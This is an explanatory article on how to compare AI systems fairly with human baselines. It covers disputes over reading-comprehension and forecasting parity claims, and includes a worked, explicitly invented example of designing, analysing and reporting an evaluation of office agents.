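Comparing the best model with ordinary people also makes practical sense, because anyone can use that model as often as they like, while very few employers can hire the best person out of 400.

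### What the critics found

An average can describe a well-defined group of models, so Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) go too far in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* when they call it "nonsensical" to combine data from models with different designs and training. But the average of these seven models describes neither Bard nor ChatGPT-4, and no user would have got that average result.

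The critics also tested newer models in December 2025, and o1-mini and GPT-5 answered every question correctly. The original finding about accuracy therefore no longer holds for AI in general, whether or not averaging was justified.

Rakshit and colleagues also criticized the test conditions. They gave the questions to 120 new people, half of whom could not look back at the text once they saw the question. That half scored 73.0%, compared with 85.2% for those who could reread. GPT-4 had scored 81% and Falcon 76% with one-word answers, according to an earlier version of the paper, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025). Both models therefore scored between the two groups of people.

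Falcon's 3-point lead over the first group means little, because a score of 76% on 40 questions has a standard error of nearly 7 points. The models also had the whole text available when they answered, so people who could reread are the better comparison. Rakshit and colleagues acknowledge this difference but prefer the stricter condition, in which people could not reread, because people normally hear language only once. That condition addresses a different question, about everyday comprehension, and they sensibly report both results.

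Their strongest criticism is probably about the grading. They asked 350 people to regrade the models' 840 longer answers, and changed a grade only when at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. This changed 191 answers from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, a net gain of 16 percentage points for the models.

Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong one on all 40 questions, although its written answers were often wrong. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) objects to methods that compare probabilities in this way because researchers can't apply them to people. The probabilities may show what the model could do in principle, but users get its written answers.

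### Why the best score is partly luck

The top scorer in a large comparison is usually both good and lucky. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) predicted that an AI model would be the most accurate at a difficult language task, deciding whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant several people, an unspecified person or one specific person. More than 40 combinations of model and prompt each labelled all 174 comments, while each of the 73 people labelled only 48.

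The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, but one student scored 95.7%, so Hartmann rejected the prediction. The published percentages suggest that the student got 44 of the 46 comments that counted right. With one more mistake, the student would have scored 93.5% and Kimi K3 would have come first. The 95% interval for the student's accuracy on comments like these runs from about 85% to 99%.

People who answer fewer items have noisier scores, so they are more likely to end up at the top or bottom. If all 73 people had a true accuracy of 80%, the best score on 46 comments would still average about 93%. With a true accuracy of 90% on 174 comments, the best of 40 equally good model configurations would gain less from luck, at most about 5 points.

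Hartmann rescored the models on the student's comments, which was a sensible check. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest with 89.9%, followed by a version of GPT-5 with 89.1%. The models generally did worse on these comments than on the full set, so the student may have had a harder selection. (Kimi K3 isn't in the published top three on these comments, so either it scored below 87.0% there or Hartmann didn't include it.)

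Rescoring gives both sides the same tasks, but it doesn't remove the effect of luck. The student was chosen for an outstanding score on these same comments, while the models were not chosen that way. A fairer test would give the student and the leading models new comments. If that is impossible, researchers can pick the winners using half of the comments and compare them on the other half.

### An average person, the best person or a crowd

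Hartmann's results also show how much depends on the choice of human standard.

| Human standard | Accuracy | Kimi K3's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who reported English-language skills | 68.5% | 26.0 |
| Better half of the annotators, after screening | 78.5% | 16.0 |
| Local students | 80.8% | 13.7 |
| Majority vote of students and those crowdworkers | 86.2% | 8.3 |
| Best person | 95.7% | −1.2 |

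A linguist who wants to know whether a model could replace a student assistant should compare it with the local students. The majority vote is relevant if the project would otherwise pay several people to label each comment. Voting cancels out many individual mistakes, so a crowd usually beats its average member, and larger crowds tend to do better than smaller ones. A paper that compares AI with "the human crowd" therefore has to report the crowd's size. The comparison could also include a majority vote of several models.

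Novices, professionals and elite experts are different populations, and you can't tell from a label alone which one a study tested. Hartmann's crowdworkers who reported English-language skills scored 68.5%, compared with 69.0% for those without. The participants were all women aged 20 to 27, because Hartmann expected them to be the best at this task. Selecting participants this way makes sense for simulating a hiring decision, but it would be a strange basis for claims about people in general.

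In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) complain that papers often leave out how many people took part and how expert they were. One claim that a machine had surpassed humans at classifying images relied on a single person. Cowley and colleagues also advise against using members of the research team as participants.

Comparing a model with a handful of people isn't much better than comparing it with one. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) compared models with five computer science students on detective cases. GPT-4.1 scored 1.45 and the students averaged 1.43, so the paper puts the model at average human level, or the 53rd percentile. But the 95% interval for that percentile runs from 0 to 91, so the model could be worse than almost everyone or better than nine people in ten.

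### Pay, time, tools and practice

Leelawat and Griffin took several steps to get good work from their five students. They paid the students by the hour, so there was no reason to rush, and doubled the pay of the top scorer on each case. The students also had a practice case, could take notes and could reread the evidence. Students who took longer did better, and time accounted for about 60% of the variation in scores. Five people are too few to establish much, but a strict time limit would probably have lowered the human average.

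In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone proposed three ways to make such comparisons fairer. As Cowley and colleagues summarise them, researchers can put human limits on machines, put machine limits on humans, and adapt the task to whoever is doing it. This advice rests on the distinction between performance and competence. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* explains that a low score may reflect how researchers gave the task rather than a lack of ability.

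Cowley and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same test items and avoiding unnecessary demands on people's memory. They also recommend running a small pilot to check that people understand the task, varying the order of the items, and asking about equipment, since a small screen can make an image harder to read. Researchers should think especially about fatigue, because models don't get tired. A long test without breaks may be fair if the real job is long and tedious, but otherwise it measures stamina as well as skill.

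The conditions should not always be equal, however. A study of whether models understand sentences as people do should limit both sides in similar ways. But a company choosing between an agent and an accountant should let each work normally, the accountant with spreadsheets and colleagues and the agent with its tools.

### Dropping people but keeping failed runs

Researchers often have good reasons to exclude people who weren't paying attention, but the comparison becomes unfair if they exclude bad data from only one group. Suppose that four fifths of the people and four fifths of the agent runs score 75%. The rest score 25%, because the people were clicking at random and the software was failing. Both groups average 65%, but excluding only the inattentive people raises the human average to 75% and creates a gap of 10 percentage points.

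| | Failed runs kept | Failed runs dropped |
|---|---|---|
| **Inattentive people kept** | People 65%, agents 65% | People 65%, agents 75% |
| **Inattentive people dropped** | People 75%, agents 65% | People 75%, agents 75% |

The two sides are equal, but either one can lead by 10 points if the researchers clean up only its data.

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested how people and 25 models interpret "if" sentences. The researchers excluded 51 of 364 people, some for getting more than three of nine simple filler questions wrong, but the paper describes no equivalent rule for the models. One of the 25 "state-of-the-art" systems was a small DistilBERT model built to copy passages out of a text. It scored zero, and probably couldn't answer a yes-or-no question at all. It clearly doesn't belong in a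 sample of current AI, but its inclusion doesn't explain the main result, because removing it would raise the models' average by only about 3 points.

Excluding people who click at random while counting an AI system's crashes can be justified, because random clicking is weak evidence about human ability and crashes matter to anyone buying the system. But inattentive workers also matter to anyone buying human work. Hartmann discarded 23 of 41 crowdworkers and still had to pay them, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from about $41 to $93. A comparison of what an employer gets should therefore include both the careless workers and the failed runs.

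Some exclusion rules guarantee a higher average score for the people who remain. Hartmann removed people who did worse than chance on comments that needed extra context, and then kept the more accurate half of the rest. Keeping the better half of any group raises its average, even if the differences are luck. Only two of the seven local students were kept, although the seven had a higher average than the selected group. Screening people with separate questions is safer. Dentella and colleagues used two trivial ones, such as whether a red door was red, and excluded only two people.

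Researchers should fix these rules before they see any scores, because afterwards they will find it hard to ignore which choice helps their argument. The plan should specify which systems qualify and on what date, what disqualifies a person, how many times researchers can rerun a system after a crash, and how to score refusals. Someone who doesn't know whether an answer came from a person or a model should decide the unclear cases, if the answers can be disguised well enough.

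If there was no such plan, the honest solution is to report the results with and without the exclusions. In the penetration-testing study, readers need to see both results because the people's lead is significant in only one of them, depending on whether the three systems that had no findings are included. In the pronoun study, Kimi K3 beats every group average and the majority vote with or without the discarded crowdworkers, so the choice of exclusion rule matters much less.

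## How parity between AI and expert forecasters has been claimed and disputed

The choice of which people and AI systems to compare is also central to a current dispute about forecasting. In 2026, two organisations compared AI with expert forecasters, and both found differences too small to be statistically significant, but the titles of their analyses give very different impressions. Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments, titled its analysis "Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone", while the Forecasting Research Institute titled its own *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

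### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus compares the AI systems in its tournaments, which it calls bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, chosen for their excellent records on the site. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros forecast 99 of them.

The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that time, without seeing what the Pros had said. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

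Metaculus picked the bot team by ranking the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer. If it had ranked them on all the questions, two bots, cassi and jonahSingerbot, would have replaced two others in the team. Both were among the six best bots on the questions shared with the Pros, while the two they would have replaced weren't in the top ten there. Choosing on all the questions would therefore have favoured bots that happened to do well on the questions used to compare the team with the Pros.

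The score for each yes/no question is:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave 60% to something that happened and the Pros gave it 70%, the bots score −15.4. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
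| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (recalculated) |

If the Pros had given 80% to the actual outcome of every question, a bot team with an average score of −20 would have given those outcomes about 65%, and one averaging −1.25 would have given them 79%.

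The bots have clearly improved. When Metaculus analysed the first four tournaments, it noted that the bots' true score might have been −15 in all of them, and an average weighted by precision also comes to about −15. The spring 2026 score is 14 points better, a difference of more than four standard errors. Comparing single tournaments is less reliable, since the improvement is about four standard errors when measured from Q2 2025 but only 1.4 when measured from Q4 2024.

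The Q4 2024 result was not significant either (p ≈ 0.08), even though the Pros' lead was seven times as large as in spring 2026. If a non-significant difference counted as parity, the bots would have reached parity in late 2024 and then lost it.

### Why the spring result was not a tie

In spring 2026, the one-sided p-value for the Pros' lead was 0.247. Metaculus correctly wrote that the result "should not be confused with a tie", because there weren't enough data to conclude that the true score was zero. The interval does, however, rule out a lead for the Pros of 5 points or more, a third of the earlier average of 15.

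The interval is also less than half as wide as the one for Q2 2025, although the number of questions barely changed (99 instead of 93). The score's standard deviation across questions fell from about 42 points to 18, presumably because the two teams disagreed less. A tournament with a fixed number of questions can therefore become more precise as the bots get closer to the Pros.

The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, probably 63 of the 99. If each team were equally likely to win any given question, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. So the Pros won significantly more questions, but their average lead wasn't significant, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If the bots gave a 40% probability to an event that happened and the Pros gave it 20%, the bots would gain 69 points, which would cancel out about 28 narrow losses of 2.5 points each.

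The average score is probably the better measure for someone who relies on the forecasts, since a confident mistake can do a lot of harm. But it also depends more on a few questions. That 69-point question alone would move the average by 0.7, more than half of the Pros' lead.

The bots' scores also varied by question type. They averaged −2.51 on the 63 yes/no questions and −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice questions, but +3.47 on the 21 questions that asked for a number on a continuous scale. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. The 2024 tournaments had only yes/no questions, so the comparable spring score is −2.51.

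### The newest result is closer to zero but less precise

The most recent tournament is described by Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which came out on 1 December. The Pros led by only 0.26 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. (The spring figure of 0.247 was one-sided, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. The two-sided equivalent is about 0.49.)

The summer p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in the spring. The minimum detectable difference therefore rose from about 5 points to 9. With an equivalence margin of 5 points, the spring result would have passed an equivalence test and the summer result would have narrowly failed, even though it was closer to zero. Wilson reports that the change between the two seasons was not significant (p = 0.784).

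### Parity for the best ten, not for all 274

In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Metaculus found the differences among these small teams too noisy to say which size was best. Performance declined beyond ten bots and levelled off at around 50. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Taking the median didn't prevent the larger team's poor score, because it had many weak bots, not just a few outliers.

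"Bots have nearly caught up with the Pros" is therefore a claim about a team of the best bots. Judging bots this way is sensible, since someone who wants good forecasts would not consult all 274 bots.

The Pros look stronger in the individual rankings. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. But these results are not independent, because the Pros could read one another's forecasts, so one person's good idea could raise all ten scores.

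The rankings also use total points, which penalises missed questions. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, answered only 71 of the 99 shared questions in the spring and came 15th. By average score it would have come fifth, ahead of six of the Pros. However, its interval was wide, and the questions it missed may have been harder for it. Using the total makes sense if a missing forecast should count as a failure.

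### What the ForecastBench announcement claimed

ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Software generates the dataset questions from templates, and they ask about standard data series such as share prices. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The leaderboard compares AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, meaning that a test had failed to reject the hypothesis of equal accuracy. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI; 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI; and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

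None of these p-values is the probability of parity, so the word "likely" in the title needs other support. FRI offered two results as support. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard of dataset questions.

FRI also cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and that the results could shift as more questions resolve. It thought the evidence was more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

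### A human baseline from one day in 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is the best-known reply. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments, companies and other organisations, so it has a commercial interest in their reputation. It mainly objects that FRI compares constantly improving AI systems with human performance measured at one point in time. It adds that the superforecasters seldom updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although research has found that teams of forecasters do better than individuals.

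The snapshot is small. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on 21 July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have been resolved. The AI systems answered other questions, up to 3,076 each, over 33 rounds. FRI therefore has to adjust for difficulty. For market questions on the main leaderboard, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score on the same questions

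The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, about 0.005 better than the superforecasters'.

The published intervals for the two scores imply a 95% interval for this gap from 0.029 in Cassi's favor to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favor. The minimum detectable difference is about 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. If Cassi's system were really no better than the market price, it would have scored significantly worse than the superforecasters in only about three in ten such comparisons. The two scores are "statistically indistinguishable", but this is weak evidence of parity on market questions.

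The superforecasters and the AI systems had different mixes of easy and hard questions, so the difficulty adjustment could also be unfair if it is easier to beat the market on hard ones. Dominus found that the average forecaster gains more on hard questions, but that correcting for the mix would change the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The adjustment therefore seems to handle question difficulty well, but it can't account for changes in the market. If prices were more accurate in 2026 than in 2024, beating them by the same amount would take more skill.

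Good Judgment's point about teamwork is reasonable but easy to overstate. The median of 39 people has some of the advantages of a crowd, and the AI systems also make only one forecast per market question. Still, FRI's baseline doesn't include the discussion and updating that Good Judgment's clients pay for. Metaculus's Pros are a closer match, since they discuss questions and make new forecasts each season.

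A fresh baseline can also change over time. Metaculus suggested that its Pros had improved between 2024 and 2025, mainly by learning to work as a team. Metaculus's scores therefore measure AI progress relative to people who are also improving.

ForecastBench scores can also change when the forecasts don't. The leaderboard converts adjusted scores to an index where always forecasting 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, behind Cassi's system at 76.6.

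The superforecasters' index had fallen by 4.7 points, although their forecasts were two years old and their adjusted score had not changed. The index fell because converting an adjusted score adds the market's average Brier score across the whole pool of questions, and that average had risen by more than a third. Cassi's 76.6 is therefore not comparable with the superforecasters' 80.3 from April.

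FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects a new round to "merely reset the clock" unless the design changes. That seems too pessimistic, because even one new round would let people and AI systems answer the same questions again.

### Many entries and many chances

Superforecasters have raised a related objection. In an FRI survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters thought the design favoured AI, partly because FRI tests several systems every two weeks, so one would eventually beat the baseline by chance.

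Luck could account for much of Cassi's lead over the superforecasters. Suppose 20 AI systems are all truly 0.012 worse than the superforecasters, and each score has a standard error of 0.009, like Cassi's. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would appear about 0.005 better than the superforecasters, which matches Cassi's actual lead. In practice, many systems answer the same questions, so their errors are related and luck would produce a smaller lead.

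Metaculus's solution of choosing the bots on different questions from those used to score them would work here too. FRI could take the system leading in July and score it only on questions it answered afterwards.

### Beating the market price

Forecasters on the main ForecastBench leaderboard, including the superforecasters, see a market price when they answer a market question. Dominus therefore tested whether each of 527 entries was more accurate than the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better.

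This doesn't refute FRI's claim, because two forecasters can be equally good without either clearly beating the market. The superforecasters didn't pass the corrected test either. Without the correction, both the superforecasters (p = 0.017) and Cassi's system (p = 0.004) beat the market.

Dominus argues that these two p-values don't need correcting, because other people had already singled out both forecasters. This is fair for the superforecasters, who have been the human standard since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which FRI named because it topped a leaderboard based largely on the same forecasts.

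Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems may just be copying the prices they are shown. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. But Dominus calculates that a forecaster who copied the displayed price would score 70.9 on the index, and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so copying alone doesn't explain its score. Copying might explain much of the performance of weaker systems, since three quarters of leaderboard entries scored no higher than 70.9.

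Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, found that leading models added almost no information to market prices over 25 ForecastBench rounds, while superforecasters added far more. The superforecasters' figure again comes from the single 2024 round. The preprint appeared in June 2026, before FRI's announcement, and its title refers to language models in general, so it doesn't settle what the best specialised systems can do.

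### Questions that reward looking things up

FRI acknowledges that dataset questions may favour AI, because they involve finding data and working out how often something has happened before. It regards market questions as a better test of human-like skill. Good Judgment replies that many market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which forecasters can largely answer from a climate database.

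This criticism limits what the result covers, but it doesn't make the comparison wrong. A company that wants forecasts of temperatures or share prices can reasonably rely on ForecastBench, but a government worried about an unfamiliar conflict would need a test that includes questions about such conflicts.

Good Judgment prefers a test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI only equalled the market, which superforecasters have consistently beaten. But the US central bank makes about eight such decisions a year, so the test can have included only about 14.

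In Good Judgment's main example, from September 2025, the superforecasters' probability of a rate cut was 100%, the market's was in the low 90s and the AI's was at one point below 90%. The cut happened, as all three had forecast. A 90% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.01, so the superforecasters gained very little from being certain. This example is much weaker evidence than either the Metaculus tournaments or ForecastBench.

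### A crowd asked once and an active market

The human standard may also help explain why studies of AI crowds disagree. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models about 208 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. To avoid giving the market newer information, Douven compared each model with the market price on the date the model's training data ended.

Every model did worse than the market, with Brier scores 1.6 to 2.6 times as high. The average of the models' forecasts scored 0.266, compared with 0.132 for the market. Some questions had resolved before a model's training data ended, so the data might have included the answers, but that would have helped the model.

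The 2024 study of twelve models found no significant difference between its AI and human crowds. Douven argues that the two results are compatible because the human forecasts used for comparison were so different. The earlier study used volunteers' forecasts from a single point in time, while market traders react to news and to one another, and those who know more can bet more often.

This is a good explanation for part of the difference, but the AI score changed as well. The human score improved from 0.19 in the earlier study to 0.132, while the AI score worsened from 0.20 to 0.266. About half of the change in the gap therefore comes from the AI systems, though the comparison is rough because the questions were different. All 15 of Douven's models scored worse than someone who always says 50%. The models had to answer without searching the internet, whereas the leading bots at Metaculus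 do extensive research.

The method of combining forecasts also affects the score. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, a plain average of the models' forecasts scored 0.313, while a weighted average that Douven had fitted to earlier questions scored 0.241. Douven's results are therefore strong evidence that models without search tools fall well short of an active market, but little evidence about the systems in FRI's announcement.

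### From "likely parity" to "equal or beat"

Both organisations' titles are defensible, but neither conveys how uncertain the result is. "Pros beat bots" describes who won the tournament, though readers may take it to mean that the Pros are reliably better. "Likely reached parity" suggests that there is positive evidence of equality.

| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Pros beat bots (spring 2026) | The Pros were slightly more accurate on 99 questions. On similar questions, they could be up to 5 points better or 2 points worse than the best bots. |
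| Pros beat bots (summer 2026) | The teams were almost level. On similar questions, either could be about 6 points better. |
| AI has likely reached parity on ForecastBench | The best AI systems in 2026 had scores close to those of superforecasters in 2024, after adjusting for different questions. On market questions, a sizeable lead for either side is still possible. |
| AI crowds fall short of human crowds (Douven) | Models without search tools were much less accurate than market prices from the same date. |

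Other people tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat the claims. Although he works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, de Neufville (2026) kept them in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explaining that "parity" meant statistically indistinguishable on ForecastBench. Three months later, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions.

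Alexander cites FRI's announcement and the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament in which AI systems held five of the top ten places in August. "Equal" may well be right for the best systems, but "beat" goes further than FRI did. In the summer tournament that Wilson described twelve days later, four of the ten Pros still finished ahead of every bot.

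## How to design, analyse and report a sound comparison

Much of the argument about AI forecasters is over what "parity" means, which is easier to settle before anyone has seen the results. For example, suppose an insurance company pays for five AI agents, which its staff use about equally for office tasks such as reconciling invoices and answering customers' letters. The company wants to know whether the agents do this work nearly as well as professionals.

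### The claim and the margin

The researchers first write down the claim they want to test: "On office tasks like this company's, the five agents' average pass rate is no more than 5 percentage points below that of professionals with at least two years' experience." A task passes if the company could use the result without correcting it. The estimand is the agents' average pass rate minus the professionals', with each agent counting equally. Refusals and crashes count as failures because staff encounter them.

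The company is asking about these five agents, so they are fixed. The professionals and tasks are samples from wider sets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers this choice in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which covers only the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which covers all similar questions. The company needs generalized accuracy because it will give the agents new tasks.

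The 5-point margin is the company's break-even point. An agent saves $6 per task, net of the staff time spent briefing it, and a failed task costs $120 to fix. Only a shortfall would worry the company, so the researchers plan a non-inferiority test, which the agents pass if the lower end of the 95% interval is above −5.

### Dividing the budget

The researchers have $150,000. They draw tasks at random from the past year's work, because a result based only on interesting tasks would not cover that work as a whole. They recruit professionals the company could plausibly hire. Preparing a task costs $100, and recruiting and training a professional costs $150. Each professional attempt costs $40 and each agent run $12, including $10 for grading.

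To calculate power, they also have to guess how much the results will vary:

- Professionals' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 8 points.
- The gap between professionals and agents varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points.
- Luck in a single attempt at a single task has a standard deviation of 34 points for a professional and 30 for an agent.

The guess about tasks matters most, and there is some reason to expect a large value. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of Keller and colleagues' work, says that question writers' difficulty labels on a science test were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 language models. Different questions may be hard for people and models, or the labels may be wrong.

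With 120 professionals, 540 tasks, 1,080 professional attempts and 2,700 agent runs, the variance of the difference is:

8²/120 + 25²/540 + 34²/1,080 + 30²/2,700 = 0.53 + 1.16 + 1.07 + 0.33 = 3.09

The standard error is therefore 1.76 points. If agents and professionals truly perform equally well, the study has an 81% chance of showing that the agents are no more than 5 points worse. The next table compares this design with others that cost about the same, between $142,000 and $150,000.

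| Tasks | Professionals | Professionals per task | Runs per agent per task | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 120 | 2 | 1 | 1.76 | 81% |
| 660 | 110 | 1 | 1 | 1.88 | 76% |
| 280 | 80 | 2 | 5 | 2.29 | 59% |
| 610 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 2.34 | 57% |
| 150 | 150 | 10 | 5 | 2.37 | 56% |

In the 540-task design, each professional does nine tasks, which takes about four and a half hours. The money needed to run each agent five times per task would be better spent on new tasks.

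Google researchers have studied a similar trade-off for people who rate AI outputs, and *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a method for choosing the number of items and raters per item. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, majority votes require many items with few raters each, while measuring the full range of opinions requires more raters per item. The insurance company only needs an average, so two professionals per task are enough.

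A simulation can check the power calculation and include complications that the formula leaves out:

1. Draw a true ability for each of the 120 professionals, and a difficulty for each task on each side.
2. Use these to generate a pass or fail for every attempt and run.
3. Remove some of the data, as dropouts and outages would.
4. Run the planned analysis and record whether the agents pass the test.
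5. Repeat this several thousand times. The share of repeats in which the agents pass is the power.

Researchers should also check how power changes when they vary their guesses. If the gap varies across tasks by 35 points instead of 25, power falls to 68%. If a tenth of the professionals drop out, power falls only to about 79%. The true difference matters more than either. If the agents are really 2 points worse, which the company would accept, the study has only a 40% chance of showing that they are within the margin.

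### Rules to fix before the study starts

The researchers then write their exclusion rules, which apply to both sides as far as possible:

- A professional qualifies by passing three of four practice tasks, which don't count towards the score.
- An attempt that produces no result within 90 minutes counts as a failure, for people and agents.
- If the researchers' own server fails, the person or agent gets one new attempt. Someone who hasn't seen the scores decides from the logs whose fault it was.
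- If a task turns out to be faulty, the researchers remove it for both sides.

In a sound comparison, researchers publicly register the plan, with the date, the margin, the main analysis and the exact version of each agent. McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a locked version, since companies can update a model during a study. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations.

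Preregistration is especially useful here because extra AI runs cost little. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers can try many combinations of model, prompt, settings and way of reading the answers until they get the result they want, sometimes without realising it. Three models, four prompts, three settings and two ways of reading the answers make 72 combinations, each with its own chance of a false positive.

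The plan should name the statistical test too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI with human reviewers of scientific papers. The difference in factual correctness between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human reviewer had a p-value of 0.046 when results were averaged for each paper, and below 0.001 in a mixed-effects model of individual comments. The difference was significant in both tests, but a slightly weaker result could have been significant in only one.

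Researchers can still change a registered plan if they say what they changed. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, lists its departures from its plan.

### Matched conditions and blind grading

The professionals and agents get the same instructions, files, software and time limit. The professionals can't use AI assistants, because the company wants a comparison with unaided work. They work in an office where researchers can check this. Their pay also matters, because bored or underpaid professionals would make the agents look better than they are.

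Papers often leave these conditions out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of image and video understanding. Of the 49 that included a human baseline, one stated a time limit and one stated the screen resolution.

Graders shouldn't know whether a person or an agent produced the work. An assistant converts all results to the same file format, removes names and other clues, and shuffles them. Two graders mark each result against a written scheme, and a third settles disagreements.

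Agents may still have a recognisable writing style, so the researchers finally ask the graders to guess the source of 200 results, half from agents and half from humans. Using all the results would be misleading, because a grader who always guessed "agent" would be right 71% of the time. If the graders do much better than chance, the researchers should report this in the paper.

Careless grading is a particular danger in a non-inferiority study because it makes the two sides look more alike. If graders give the wrong verdict on 10% of results at random, the measured gap will be about a fifth smaller than the true one. Agents that are 6 points worse would then appear only 4.8 points worse, which is inside the margin.

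### The invented results

The professionals pass 71.0% of their attempts and the agents 70.6%. The average paired difference is therefore −0.4 points.

Across the 540 tasks, the differences have a standard deviation of about 38 points, so the ordinary paired standard error is 1.6 points. This is slightly too small, because each professional did nine tasks, and a very good or bad professional affects all nine differences. A mixed-effects model that includes the professionals raises the standard error to 1.8. The 95% interval is then −3.9 to 3.1, and the agents pass because its lower end is above −5.

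The leave-one-out table shows how much this depends on each agent. The standard error stays close to 1.8 throughout.

| Agent removed | Its pass rate | Difference without it | 95% interval | No more than 5 points worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.4 | −3.9 to 3.1 | Yes |
| A | 77% | −2.0 | −5.5 to 1.5 | Not shown |
| B | 74% | −1.3 | −4.8 to 2.3 | Yes |
| C | 73% | −1.0 | −4.5 to 2.5 | Yes |
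| D | 72% | −0.8 | −4.3 to 2.8 | Yes |
| E | 57% | +3.0 | −0.5 to 6.5 | Yes |

The planned conclusion still holds, because the claim was about all five agents, but the study could not have supported it without agent A. Agent E scored 14 points below the professionals, with an interval from about −18 to −10, so the sensible decision is to stop using it. The other four agents' 3-point lead is probably slightly too high, because the researchers dropped E after seeing its score.

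The agents produced no result in 108 of their 2,700 runs, and the professionals gave up on 22 of their 1,080 attempts.

| Treatment of unfinished work | Professionals | Agents | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (planned) | 71.0% | 70.6% | −0.4 | −3.9 to 3.1 |
| Drop for both sides | 72.5% | 73.5% | +1.0 | −2.5 to 4.5 |
| Drop for agents only | 71.0% | 73.5% | +2.5 | −1.0 to 6.0 |

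The agents pass the test in all three rows, so the choice doesn't affect the verdict here, though it does affect which side appears to be ahead.

### How to word the conclusion

Two checks sort most conclusions about a difference into four categories. A result shows a difference if the 95% interval excludes zero. It shows equivalence if the whole 90% interval is inside the margin, here −5 to 5. Only the "equivalent" row below comes from the invented study.

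| Verdict | Difference and 95% interval | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Different | −7.0 (−10.5 to −3.5) | "The agents did worse than the professionals, passing 7 points fewer tasks (95% interval 3.5 to 10.5)." |
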